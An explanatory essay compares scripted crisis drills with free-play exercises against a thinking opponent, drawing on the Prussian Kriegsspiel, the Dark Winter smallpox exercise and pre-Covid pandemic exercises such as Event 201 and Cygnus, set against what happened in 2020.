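# Scripted crisis drills and free-play exercises against a thinking opponent

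## How crisis exercises work, and what a thinking opponent changes

A crisis exercise is a rehearsal in which people who would have to respond to a disaster, an attack or a war practise their response with nothing real at stake. Most exercises are meant to train staff or test a plan, such as by checking whether the night shift knows whom to phone or whether hospitals have the beds the plan counts on. Some exercises are meant to persuade. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US disaster agency's manual for organisations from city halls to private firms, lists "changes in perceptions" about plans and policies among the proper aims of a discussion exercise. In practice, that can mean showing a minister or a board how bad a neglected problem could get. These aims can conflict, because an exercise meant to alarm its players needs the crisis to go badly, while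 a fair test must allow the response to succeed or fail.

The cheapest common crisis exercise is the tabletop, a discussion in which players, often in assigned roles, say how they would respond to a described crisis. In a functional exercise, the staff of a command centre work in real time with real phones and forms, but the ambulances and troops they send out are usually imaginary. A full-scale exercise moves real people and vehicles. A war game puts players, usually on two or more teams, into a conflict or competition where their choices have consequences. The analyst Peter Perla, in a definition the Naval Postgraduate School reproduces, writes that the flow of events in a war game "shapes and is shaped by" the players' decisions.

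Professions use the terms "exercise" and "game" differently. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* warns against confusing war games with exercises, because exercises generally assess how well people follow their training, while war games require them to make their own decisions. FEMA, however, counts games as one kind of exercise.

### The script and the people who run it

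In a scripted exercise, the planners fix the main events beforehand, and those events happen whatever the players decide. The planners start by setting objectives. One sample objective in FEMA's manual is for the staff of a fictional Central City to send out a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of first hearing of it. The planners use the objectives to write a scenario, which is the story of the crisis, and then a timetable called the master scenario events list. Each line gives a time, a sender, a recipient, a message, the response the planners expect and the objective the line serves.

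The messages, called injects, are pieces of news, memos or events that the organisers give the players at set times. In Central City the first might be a phone call from a lorry driver (an invented detail; FEMA supplies only the objective). The caller is a member of the control cell, also called the white cell, the group of organisers who run the exercise, deliver the injects and rule on results. Some of them play everyone who is not in the room, such as the governor's office or the press. If the players send the alert, an evaluator writes down the time. If they forget, the controllers can release what FEMA calls a contingency inject, perhaps a reporter asking why nobody has warned the public, to give them a second chance to take the expected action on the list. If the players act sooner than the planners foresaw, the controllers note it and let play continue.

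After the exercise, the evaluators compare what they saw with the plan and write an after-action report, which describes what happened and what the organisation should correct. FEMA pairs the report with an improvement plan used to track each correction until it is finished.

Scripted drills work well for many purposes. Every objective gets tested, and two cities can run the same script and compare their times. Scripted drills are also quicker to plan. Kick (2005), in *Cyber Warfare Exercise Overview*, a guide from the US research organisation MITRE, allows one to two months to plan a scripted tabletop on a computer attack, against 12 to 18 months for a real attack by a friendly team on an organisation whose staff do not know it is coming.

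A scripted exercise is limited because its story has a planned outcome, and the control cell uses contingency injects to steer the players back towards it. *Cyber Exercise Playbook* (Kick, 2014) uses a US military definition in which the events list is there to guide an exercise "towards specific outcomes". Krisjand Rothweiler, a US Army officer writing in the military affairs journal The Strategy Bridge, compared the usual headquarters exercise to sending a platoon to attack plastic targets that pop up on a timer. He reported that staffs get through such events by repeating "We always win in the end." This is one officer's complaint, not a survey, but the mechanism he describes follows from the design, because scripted events, like the timed targets, appear whether the plan was good or bad.

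### Free play, from the Prussian war game onwards

In free play each side chooses its own actions, and nobody fixes the outcome beforehand. The format is about two centuries old. Henning, a historian of the Prussian *Kriegsspiel* ("war game"), calls it the first professional war game adopted by a military organisation. Schuurman's *A Game of Contexts* (2019) describes Georg Leopold von Reiswitz's 1812 version. Two teams of officers sat in separate rooms, and an umpire told each team the general situation, its forces and its mission. Every turn the teams gave the umpire written orders, and the umpire applied the rules and could forbid unrealistic moves. A discussion of the decisions followed each game. In 1824 Reiswitz's son replaced the game board with a map and added dice, with tables that converted each throw into casualties. CoSimWue's *The Prussian "Kriegsspiel"* (2019) reports that Karl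 von Müffling, the chief of the general staff, watched a demonstration that year, exclaimed that it was not a game but "a school for war", and within weeks had a royal order to supply every regiment with the game.

Nearly all the parts of a modern free-play exercise are already there. The people who play the opponent are now called the red team, or the opposing force in military training, and those who defend or respond are called the blue team. Rules still limit what each side may do. In computer security, the organisers agree written rules of engagement before any attack begins. The modern equivalent of the separate rooms is what Burns's *War Gamers' Handbook*, the US Naval War College's guide for its own staff, calls a closed game, in which each side learns only what it would realistically know and only the umpires know the true situation. In an open game, everyone can see all the information.

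The Prussians had the most trouble with adjudication, which means deciding what effect a player's action has. Lieutenant Jakob Meckel complained in 1873 that the dice and tables were slow and produced nonsense. In his example, three platoons attack two well-placed ones across open ground. Once the attackers have lost a third of their men, the numbers are equal, so the table gives them a good chance of winning, although real soldiers would have lost heart long before. Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)* records that some players made matters worse by exploiting the rules to win and neglecting the tactics. In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois dropped the dice, tables and detailed rules. His umpire judged who had won each clash and had to give reasons afterwards.

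Soldiers came to call the older form the rigid war game and Verdy's the free war game. "Free" referred to the umpire's freedom, since both sides chose their own moves in either form. Even the most rigid Prussian game therefore had a thinking opponent, which a scripted exercise lacks.

Verdy's contemporaries saw at once that his solution needed very good umpires, and some thought that ordinary regiments should stay with the tables. The Naval War College now mostly uses free adjudication, because its games deal with large questions that no table covers. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that the common methods become unreliable on such questions, where there is little experience or data, and that a main cause is treating umpires as impartial when they are the dominant players. If that is right, much of the power that the writer of an events list held passes in free play to whoever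 rules on results, and a clever red team can still lose because the umpire is sure that the blue plan works.

### What an organiser can fix or leave free

Free play almost always has limits, though Slate's *How Do the Pentagon's "War Games" Work?* explains it as "anything goes". An organiser makes several separate choices about the opponent, and can fix some and leave others open. For an exercise about an attack on a company's computers, those choices might look like this.

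| | Fixed beforehand | Left free |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's goal | Steal the payroll file | Hurt the company as much as possible, by the red team's own reckoning |
| Means | One fraudulent email with a known attachment | Any method that the rules of engagement allow |
| Timing | Day one, 10:00 | Whenever the defenders look weakest, nights included |
| Choice of target | The finance server | Whatever looks softest after some scouting |
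| Final outcome | The staff restore service on day two | Whatever follows from play, defeat included |

An exercise that fits the middle column in every row is fully scripted, and one that fits the right column in every row is about as free as an exercise can be. Many fall in between. Burns describes a game in which the control cell plays an opponent but has "no intent to try to win", so the opponent's moves may vary but its goal does not. Rothweiler wanted headquarters exercises to keep their events list and storyline but to staff the white cell with capable people who react to the players, raising the pace when the staff cope well and easing off when they struggle. That would be a large improvement on a timer, but the white cell would still be acting as a teacher, since a real enemy who saw the staff struggling would press harder.

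Players can be free to make their own decisions even when no opponent is free to respond. In a typical tabletop exercise, they can close the airports or overrule their own experts, and may come away feeling that the exercise was unscripted, but the organisers wrote the injects in advance. NATO's handbook allows this even in a war game. It requires players who make decisions and face the consequences, but treats an active opposing force as only one of several possible sources of difficulty, which also include scripted injects and a shortage of money. Dark Winter, a 2001 smallpox exercise, gave its players real latitude but gave the attacker none. In Locked Shields, a cyber exercise, the defenders face live attackers.

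A live attack can still be scripted, since a red team can carry out real scans from a list, at the minute the list prescribes. Two officers with a map and a good umpire, meanwhile, can play an entirely free exercise without touching a computer. Kick's 2005 guide is still right that handing a security engineer a card that says "your network is being scanned" is very different from letting the engineer find the scan in the logs. It compares this to the difference between seeing pictures of Everest and climbing it.

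Some crises can be rehearsed well without an opponent. A hurricane does not change course because a city has moved its pumps, so a script based on a well-researched storm may test the city about as well as any exercise could. Scripts are less adequate when the danger comes from someone who can study the defences first.

### Four routes: an illustration

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a site has four ways in, and that the defenders stop an attack along them with chances of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Nobody at the site knows these numbers, and the exercise is supposed to reveal something about them. If a script picks the route at random, each being equally likely, then over many runs the defenders stop this share of the attacks:

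(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.725

The defenders' success rate falls from 72.5%, which management might consider respectable, to 30% when a red team scouts the site, finds the fourth route and uses it, even though the defenders are as capable as before.

The two figures also point to different repairs. Raising the third route from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts the average to 0.75 but doesn't help against an opponent who has found the fourth. Raising the fourth route from 0.3 to 0.8 lifts the average to 0.85 and the worst case to 0.8. Few organisations can hold the many exercises needed to estimate an average. One that holds a single exercise a year, with a random route each time, has about a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of never testing the fourth route in five years.

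The example's most important assumption is that the opponent can discover the weak route. A red team that knows nothing and guesses does no better than the random script. If it finds the weak route half the time and otherwise guesses, the defenders stop about 51% of its attacks (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.725). The result therefore depends heavily on whether the organisers give the red team the floor plans or make it find the weak route itself. The right choice depends on what real attackers could learn, for instance from an insider. The example also assumes that every route is worth the same to the attacker, that the defenders do not reinforce the weak route when they notice someone looking at it, and that there are no other routes. When chance determines the route, the average across routes is the right measure.

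A planner who already suspected the fourth route could write it into the script and find the 0.3 without an opponent. Routes that no planner suspects are harder to find. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who won the Nobel prize in 2005, made the general point in a 1987 essay on war games and exercises, which Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling: A Person Cannot Draw Up a List of Things That…* (2020) quotes at length. Schelling had worked on the crisis games that, according to Arms Control Wonk (2017), brought officials as senior as Robert Kennedy to Camp David in the early 1960s. He wrote that games hold people's attention and let them try out policies they would not yet propose in earnest, but that ordinary analysis could in principle reach the same results without those benefits. The exception is that a person, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot "draw up a list of the things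 that would never occur to him".

The events list for a scripted drill contains only events that somebody thought of. That is a strong argument for involving a second person, but a somewhat weaker one for making that person an opponent, since a well-chosen outsider could also write a script that surprises the players. A red team has blind spots too, and probably shares many of them with the blue team if its members come from the same staff, as Rothweiler proposes. But a red team can adapt during the exercise, whereas the outsider has to finish the script before it begins. On the second day, after the defenders have done something nobody planned for, the red team can look for whatever they have just left unprotected.

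## Dark Winter, 2001: a smallpox attack told by script

Dark Winter, held at Andrews Air Force Base outside Washington on 22 and 23 June 2001, is probably the best-known scripted exercise about a deliberate attack. Twelve current and former senior government or military officials played the National Security Council, which advises the American president on defence and foreign policy, during an outbreak of smallpox. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president. James Woolsey, a former head of the CIA, played the head of the CIA, and Frank Keating, then governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Five working journalists questioned Nunn at a mock press conference.

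According to *Dark Winter*, a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which later ran the pandemic exercise Event 201, the idea came from John Hamre. He headed the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins centre wrote the exercise with Randall Larsen and Mark DeMier of ANSER, a research company, and all four ran it as controllers. Hamre told Congress that neither the government nor any contractor had paid for it. Two non-profit bodies funded it, one of them an Oklahoma City institute for the prevention of terrorism.

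### Three meetings in two weeks

The 44-page script *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001) contains nearly everything the organisers told the players. Controllers playing deputies and special assistants briefed them. Individual players received memos on matters within their jobs, and everyone saw newspaper summaries and video news clips.

The first meeting took place on an imaginary 9 December 2002. The council expected to discuss Iraqi troops near the Kuwaiti border, but Nunn opened with the news that smallpox had appeared in Oklahoma City. The disease no longer existed in nature, had no treatment and would kill at least 30% of those who caught it. O'Toole, playing a deputy health secretary, reported 20 confirmed cases, all in Oklahoma City, and 30 suspected ones in Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania. The patients had presumably caught the virus around 1 December.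 One of O'Toole's slides gave the historical rate of spread as 13 to 20 new infections per case.

The country had 12 million doses of vaccine, and about 11.3 million people lived in and around the three affected cities. The players received three options. The most sparing, vaccinating only patients' contacts and key workers, would leave 8.9 million doses. The most generous, vaccinating everyone in the three cities and sending a share to every state, would leave 1.4 million. Hamre later told a congressional subcommittee that the council chose ring vaccination, which means vaccinating the people around each patient (House Committee on Government Reform, *Combating Terrorism*, 2002). It also set doses aside for emergency workers and new outbreaks.

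At the second meeting, six simulated days later, the players learned that there had been 2,000 cases in 15 states and 300 deaths, and that only 1.25 million doses of vaccine remained. According to a slide, political pressure had grown as cases rose, so from 11 December each of the first three states had received a million doses and each of 12 others half a million. Those doses, plus 1.75 million for the armed forces and the National Guard, total 10.75 million, which accounts for all the vaccine gone from the stockpile. The council had chosen to ration the vaccine, but scripted events between the meetings undid that policy without any decision by the players.

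By the third meeting, on 22 December, there were 16,000 cases in 25 states and 1,000 deaths, 200 of them from the vaccine. No vaccine was left, and the next supply was about a month away. A chart projected 30,000 cases, then 300,000, then three million by 6 February, with a million deaths. Each generation of cases was ten times the size of the one before. The speaker's notes for the chart called these numbers "highly speculative".

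### What the attacker does

The attacker acted once more after the first release. Thirty minutes before the end of the third meeting, the players learned that three newspapers had received anonymous letters demanding that the United States withdraw its forces from Saudi Arabia and its warships from the Persian Gulf within a week. The letters threatened new attacks with anthrax, plague and smallpox, and included a genetic fingerprint of the virus as proof of their origin. The exercise ended long before the deadline.

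No decision by the players could change any of this. The attackers had released the virus eight days before the council first met, and a memo at the second meeting advised that they had probably left the country. The script has only one version of the letters and no reply to anything the council might offer or threaten. Lakoff, in *Unprepared*, a book about global health emergencies, notes that the political games played at the RAND Corporation in the 1960s had a red team and that Dark Winter had none, which left "Nature" as the only opponent. The attacker serves only to bring smallpox into Oklahoma City, and the players then face an epidemic. A natural outbreak of the same size in the same places would have made for much the same two-day exercise, apart from the hunt for a culprit.

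It is less clear whether the players could change the course of the epidemic. *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) reports that the controllers worked the players' decisions into the story "to the extent possible", and that key decisions affected the outcome. But Lakoff concludes that, under the exercise's assumptions, no decision could have averted disaster. The published script contains only what the players received, so readers cannot tell from it whether the controllers had lower case counts ready in case the council did better. In the script, thousands of people had already caught the virus before the council first met, and no policy could undo those infections.

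The players felt free to make their own decisions. Keating told the subcommittee that there had been "no script whatsoever" after the opening remarks, which was fair in one sense. When he heard how contagious the disease was, he closed Oklahoma's airports and roads to everything but essential supplies, and he cited his position as governor when a general asked what authority he had to do so.

Because no one played the attacker, Dark Winter could not show what an enemy might do once the vaccine had run out, or whether the crowds at vaccination clinics would become a target. Several participants thought of such moves themselves. Jerome Hauer, who played the head of FEMA, warned the subcommittee that attackers could infect volunteers abroad and send them into the country with nothing for a border guard to find. Nunn recalled an adviser asking whether the vaccine that Russia donated might be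 sabotaged. Years later, in the RECOIL OFFGRID interview *Operation Dark Winter*, Larsen said that a thinking enemy would probably flood social media with disinformation. Rumours spread in the script, but nobody plants them or changes them when the government responds.

### What the players discovered and what the organisers told them

O'Toole and colleagues drew their lessons from what the players said and decided during the exercise, and from the players' later testimony and interviews, so they are good evidence about how experienced leaders argue and what they don't know. The lessons are weaker evidence about hospitals or the public, because no hospital took part and the public appeared only in the news clips.

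The vaccine shortage was real and already known. The exercise added a dispute over who should be vaccinated first. According to Nunn, the defence secretary demanded about three million doses for the military at the outset, while those speaking for the states insisted that nurses and police officers were the front line. O'Toole and colleagues concluded that a lack of vaccine or drugs severely limits what leaders can do. The later meetings, where participants turned to discussing confining people by force, support this conclusion.

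The finding on hospitals has less support. The organisers' summary lists as a finding that American health care had no spare capacity. But the players had already seen this claim on a slide at the first meeting, with a note that it was doubtful hospitals could sustain even 10% more patients. At the second meeting they heard that 20 of Oklahoma's 138 hospitals had closed. The lack of capacity was therefore a premise of the exercise, and was not tested during the two days. The claim may well have been correct, and Nunn gave a sensible reason for it, which is that market pressure for efficiency removes slack.

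The conflict between federal and state authority is the most convincing result, because the players produced most of it themselves. The script supplied a fictional governor of Texas, who used his National Guard to close the border with Oklahoma. Nunn's national security advisers all urged him to take federal command of the Texas Guard. He refused, fearing that troops who thought they were protecting their own families would disobey, and sent Keating out of the room to negotiate. Keating told Congress that the other players' ignorance of state and local responders, "if not prejudice" against them, had surprised him. O'Toole and colleagues list unclear priorities and uncertain legal powers among their lessons, and several players who had held such powers in office disagreed during the exercise about how to use them.

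Leaders also lacked information. Nunn had to reassure the country at a press conference without knowing how far the disease had spread, and he complained that Woolsey had given him plenty of policy advice and "not one ounce of intelligence". The script's writers had given Woolsey almost none to pass on. But a real president would also spend the first days not knowing whom to isolate, because smallpox takes 9 to 17 days to produce symptoms. O'Toole and colleagues found that leaders were unfamiliar with this kind of attack and would depend on doctors and public health officials for data and advice.

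Their last lesson is about public messages. They argued that leaders must win the public's trust and cooperation, because ordinary people's behaviour would decide whether the disease stopped spreading. Nunn came away convinced that health officials would be the most credible spokespeople. That is plausible, but Dark Winter could not test it, because the riots in Philadelphia were scripted on a slide and a better speech by Nunn could not have changed them.

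### How many people does each case infect?

The fiercest dispute about Dark Winter is over how fast smallpox spreads. Lakoff reports that the designers studied 34 European outbreaks from 1958 to 1973 and took their rate from Yugoslavia in 1972 because it would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely. *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* objects that the designers ignored the social conditions of that outbreak, which mainly struck marginalised Kosovan Albanians with little public health provision. Its rate may therefore be a poor guide to how smallpox would spread in Oklahoma City. According to the organisers' summary, Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, imposed a quarantine and vaccinated the whole country of 20 million, whereas Nunn did not have enough doses to vaccinate his whole country.

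Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, most of them at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, assumed in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (2001) that each case infects three others. A critical Fox News column, *smallpox attack exaggerated*, quoted CDC researchers as saying that an average above two "cannot be demonstrated reliably". The column also cited the last natural case, in 1977, when 12 unvaccinated people had face-to-face contact with the patient and none fell ill. *Modeling for a Smallpox-vaccination Policy against Possible Bioterrorism in Japan* used a higher rate of 6.87, drawn from an earlier estimate of 4.52 to 10.1. Dark Winter's tenfold growth is thus at the top of the published range, and the 13 to 20 on O'Toole's slide is above it.

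The differences compound quickly. The table starts with the 3,000 first-generation cases on the Dark Winter chart and multiplies three times in a row, under the chart's assumption that nothing slows the spread.

| New infections per case | Source | Cases in the fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | CDC researchers, quoted by Fox News | 24,000 |
| 3 | Meltzer and colleagues | 81,000 |
| 6.87 | The Japanese model | about 973,000 |
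| 10 | Dark Winter | 3,000,000 |

Larsen replied in the RECOIL OFFGRID interview that the criticism lacked credibility and was irrelevant anyway, since the purpose was to see whether the country was prepared. He also said the exercise had used a rate of three, which does not match the script, though he was speaking long after the event.

His point about relevance is partly right. The quarrel over the Texas Guard would have gone much the same way at any rate of spread, and vaccine would still have run short. Meltzer and colleagues found that past outbreaks had taken a median of 2,155 doses per case to stop. At that ratio, the first 3,000 cases would have required about 6.5 million doses, more than half the stock of 12 million. Past outbreaks were far smaller, so the ratio may not apply, but it gives little reason to think the stock was ample.

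Whether the council's response could have worked, however, depends heavily on the rate. An outbreak shrinks only when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Isolation and vaccination must therefore prevent more than two-thirds of infections if the rate is three, and more than nine-tenths if it is ten. In Meltzer and colleagues' model, an outbreak that began with 100 infected people ended within a year, after about 4,200 cases, if health workers isolated a quarter of the visibly ill each day and vaccination cut transmission by a third. The council chose a similar response on its first night, but Dark Winter began with a much larger attack.

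A high transmission rate is easiest to defend for the first days of the outbreak. The review *Transmission patterns of smallpox* concentrates on spread from the first cases to the next generation, because much of this spread often happens before anyone recognises the outbreak. But in the chart, cases keep multiplying by ten into February, when schools had already closed across the country and people were avoiding one another. Another review, *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics*, found that smallpox models rested on such different assumptions that their policy implications differed widely. A fair test of the council's policy would therefore have needed at least two runs, one at a low rate and one at a high rate.

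### An exercise meant to persuade

According to Lakoff, the designers meant Dark Winter to make the threat of biological attack vivid, not to produce a forecast. Experts had spent the late 1990s trying to interest security officials in something that had never happened on a large scale. The designers said they wanted to raise awareness among senior national security experts and to "catalyze actions" on prevention and response. They chose famous players partly because current officials would believe them afterwards, and they cut the news clips into a film for briefings. Christopher Shays, who chaired the congressional hearing, said he had felt as if he were in the middle of a movie and wanted to know how it turned out. His staff told him the organisers had stopped the exercise before any resolution.

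The organisers were open about wanting to persuade, but it is a problem when people treat the story as evidence. Scientific American later reported that Dark Winter "predicts" up to three million infections and one million deaths, figures that the script had called highly speculative. The magazine added that Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, had referred to the exercise several times, and that the government's plan to vaccinate 10.5 million people against smallpox was based partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models.

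It is hard to establish how much the exercise changed policy, because much of the work had already begun. Before the exercise, the government had ordered 40 million new doses of smallpox vaccine for delivery by 2005. At the hearing in July 2001, Hamre said that the vice president's office was already reviewing preparations for such attacks, and Shays counted 20 hearings or briefings on the subject. In his written testimony, Nunn (2001) recalled Shays asking two years earlier whether the country was prepared, and the answer had been no.

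Larsen said the White House asked for a briefing about nine days after the attacks of 11 September, before the first anthrax letter came to light. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* dates that letter's arrival at a media company in Florida to about three weeks after the attacks. More letters to news organisations and politicians followed. During the anthrax scare, senators watched a short Dark Winter presentation before the session published as the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 107-431*. Lakoff adds that Vice President Dick Cheney and Tom Ridge, the homeland security secretary, also received briefings, and that the CDC later paid for a nationwide programme of public health exercises.

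Foley (2017), in *A Nation Unprepared*, credits the surge of spending that followed to the exercise and the anthrax letters together. No one can separate their effects with any confidence, but a real attack would surely have increased spending without any exercise. Dark Winter's influence is easier to see in the choice of disease. Anthrax does not pass from person to person, so the letters alone gave little reason to vaccinate millions of people against smallpox. Concern about smallpox predated the exercise, however. Lakoff describes a 1999 meeting at which government biodefence experts had unanimously ranked it first. The exercise may have done the most to bring their ranking to people with the power to act on it.

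Dark Winter seems to have had less effect on general readiness. Larsen later directed a commission on weapons of mass destruction, which in January 2010 gave the country an F for its ability to respond to a biological attack. Foley, writing after the Ebola crisis of 2014 to 2016, judged that the government had still not learned the lessons of Dark Winter.

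## Event 201 and other pandemic exercises, checked against Covid-19

The smallpox attack on the United States scripted in Dark Winter never happened, but several later exercises can be compared with a real event. Between 2016 and 2019, the British and American governments and a group of private organisers ran scripted exercises on large outbreaks of respiratory disease, and by January 2020 a real pandemic was spreading. Scripts ought to do best on this kind of hazard because a virus, unlike a human opponent, can't study the defences before it arrives.

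### Four exercises, 2016 to 2019

Event 201 was a three-and-a-half-hour exercise held in a New York hotel on 18 October 2019, about ten weeks before the first reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security hosted it with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation, according to the centre's own account, *Event 201*. Thomas Inglesby and Randall Larsen, who had helped to write Dark Winter, were on the team. The 15 players included George Gao, the head of China's disease control agency; Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA; and managers from Lufthansa, Marriott and UPS. They formed what Diplomatic Courier's *A Global Health Crisis in Four Parts* calls a "Pandemic Emergency Board" and discussed medical supplies, trade and travel, finance, and communications, with recorded news broadcasts and staff briefings between discussions.

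The fictional coronavirus was modelled on SARS, but people with mild symptoms could pass it on. It spread from bats to pigs to people on Brazilian farms, and then by air to Portugal, the United States, China and other countries. Cases doubled every week in the early months. Some countries controlled it for a while, but it kept coming back until none could. There was no prospect of a vaccine in the first year, and after 18 months 65 million people had died. Covid-19 had caused just over seven million reported deaths by March 2024. The true number is far higher, but the fictional virus was clearly more lethal.

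The organisers published seven recommendations. They wanted governments to plan how to use companies' logistics, enlarge international stockpiles, build capacity for making vaccines, treatments and tests, and keep travel and trade moving. They also called for more emergency finance, for businesses to lobby for preparedness, and for better ways of countering false information. The team's leader, Eric Toner, said in Contagion's *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics* that such exercises are "primarily educational tools", and the organisers had chosen the dilemmas beforehand, so the list probably reflects what well-informed people already believed in 2019 more than what the exercise discovered.

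Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was a much larger test of working organisations. Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the official report, describes more than 950 participants from 13 government departments, the health services, the devolved governments, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which are partnerships of councils, emergency services and other local bodies. Most worked from their usual places and communicated by phone and email. The exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the British government's crisis centre. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. Vaccine had been ordered but had not arrived.

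The Exercise Cygnus report found the command structure sound but the plans, policies and capability "currently not sufficient to cope" with a severe pandemic. Some organisations had no plans, or had plans too new for anyone to have trained on, and others relied on what staff remembered of the mild swine flu of 2009. As the fictional hospitals filled, players considered rationing treatment by patients' chances of benefiting, but no one prepared a strategy for explaining this to the public. One official message told people that the country was "well prepared for Swan Flu", the exercise's fictional disease.

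Britain had also held a smaller exercise that February, called Alice, on an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. In *Module 1 report*, the first from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, its chair Hallett (2024) describes how the simulated outbreak grew from three hospital patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. The participants asked how South Korea had handled its own MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a test that laboratories could scale up and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

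The American exercise series Crimson Contagion ended with a four-day functional exercise in August 2019. The US health department's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (HHS, 2020) lists 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private health organisations as participants. In the scenario, tourists carried a new bird flu out of China, and play started 47 days after the first American case. The scripted forecast was 110 million people ill, 7.7 million in hospital and 586,000 dead.

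Both flu scripts used reasonable death rates. The American figures imply that about 0.5% of the sick would die. The British figures imply roughly 0.6% to 1.2%, if half of some 65 million people fell ill. Epidemiologists' early estimates for Covid-19 were similar, so the failures of 2020 didn't happen because planners had imagined too few deaths.

### The gaps, set beside 2020

| Gap | Where it came up before 2020 | How it stood when Covid-19 arrived |
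|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Alice, Crimson Contagion | Foreseen, uncorrected |
| Hospital and care capacity | Cygnus | Foreseen, largely uncorrected |
| Lines of authority | Crimson Contagion | Foreseen, with five months to act |
| Mass testing and tracing | Alice, for a small outbreak | Missed at the scale that mattered |
| Lockdowns | School closures and home working in Crimson Contagion | Missed in Britain, partly foreseen in the United States |
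| False information | Event 201 | Foreseen |
| Borders and trade | Event 201, Alice | Foreseen, with no agreed answer |

HHS stated plainly that the country could not make enough N95 masks, gloves or syringes, that foreign governments would keep supplies for their own citizens, and that any delay in funding would let other buyers get supplies first. That is a fair description of the scramble for protective equipment in spring 2020. But officials must have known most of this before the exercise, as with the full hospitals in Dark Winter, because a four-day simulation cannot reveal how many mask factories a country has. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* (2026), on the British Inquiry's later report about procurement, describes billions wasted on protective equipment and a "misguided" priority lane for would-be suppliers. Neither problem is among the main findings of any of the exercises.

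Cygnus was closer to what later happened in hospitals. The plan for a severe pandemic was to free beds by moving patients into social care, and local responders doubted that the care system could look after them. In spring 2020 English hospitals did discharge thousands of patients to care homes, at first without testing them for the virus. Hallett found that private care home providers could not learn from Cygnus because the government had not shared the results with them.

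The most valuable finding in the Crimson Contagion report is the confusion over who was in charge, because the participants produced it themselves. Officials had agreed beforehand that HHS would lead and would write a single White House briefing for the whole government. On the second day, FEMA sent its own briefing, in its usual format and with some different information. HHS had no means of giving orders or money to other departments, and nobody was sure whether the Stafford Act, the law that releases federal disaster funds, covered a pandemic. States had no form for requesting ventilators, so they wrote their requests in prose and often heard nothing back. The exercise had identified the problem correctly, but the government had to improvise a solution in March 2020, when President Trump declared an emergency under the Stafford Act and FEMA took over the lead within a week.

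The exercises did worse on testing. Hallett concluded that none of the four British nations had practised mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown in an exercise before Covid-19. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, told the Inquiry that the agency had never planned to test or trace on a mass scale. It used "large scale" to describe an outbreak of a dangerous new disease involving a few hundred people. Britain had to build a mass system from scratch during the emergency. In the United States, faulty test kits from the CDC delayed testing for much of February 2020. Crimson Contagion could not have exposed that weakness because its players started at a point in the scenario when the virus was already in many cities.

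The idea of a lockdown came up in Britain after Cygnus, not during it. In February 2017 a ministerial committee agreed that the government should consider encouraging people without essential jobs to stay at home, but the work plan that officials drew up two months later left this out. American planners got further with the practical side. When the CDC advised states in the American exercise to delay the school year by six weeks, some schools closed and others stayed open, which caused confusion. Chicago's health department estimated that closure would cost the city roughly $40 million a week. State officials worried about children whose only hot meals came from school, and were less inclined to follow the advice unless emergency money came first. The report recommended that future exercises include the politics of a pandemic.

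Event 201 deserves credit for devoting a session to false information. Rumours soon spread online that the exercise proved its organisers had planned the pandemic. Cygnus, by contrast, had no live rolling news, and Public Health England admitted that players had relied on "unsubstantiated assumptions" about how the public would react.

The exercises differed on border measures. The Event 201 recommendations warned that fear had led to unjustified border measures in past outbreaks, and called on governments to keep key routes open. Participants in Alice had noted that temperature screening at the border was part of South Korea's response. In 2020 Taiwan limited the spread of Covid-19 with early travel restrictions, rapid testing and quarantine. Taiwan's experience counts against treating open travel as the default, but it doesn't refute the Event 201 advice, much of which concerned keeping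 goods moving and protecting transport workers. Britain had not settled on either approach. Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told the Inquiry there had been "no preparedness at all" for health measures at the border.

Hindsight makes all these exercises look a little better than they were, because a long enough list of warnings will include some that come true. Cygnus produced 22 detailed lessons, and those about distributing flu antivirals were no use against a coronavirus.

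### What happened to the lessons

Two of the exercises came too late to be a fair test of whether governments learn. Event 201 took place only ten weeks before the first reports of Covid-19. HHS dated the after-action report on its own exercise January 2020, the month the United States found its first case. Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes an October 2019 draft of the report marked "not to be disclosed". HuffPost, summarising the same investigation, says the administration did little about many of the lessons. That may be so, but a country cannot build a mask industry in five months, and Congress would have had to provide the money for the $10 billion fund that the report proposed.

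Accounts conflict on what Britain did in the more than three years between Cygnus and Covid-19. In October 2020 a ministerial statement, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020), said that the government had accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each. It gave the example of a draft pandemic influenza bill, which officials quickly adapted into emergency legislation in 2020. This is probably the clearest case of one of these exercises improving the response.

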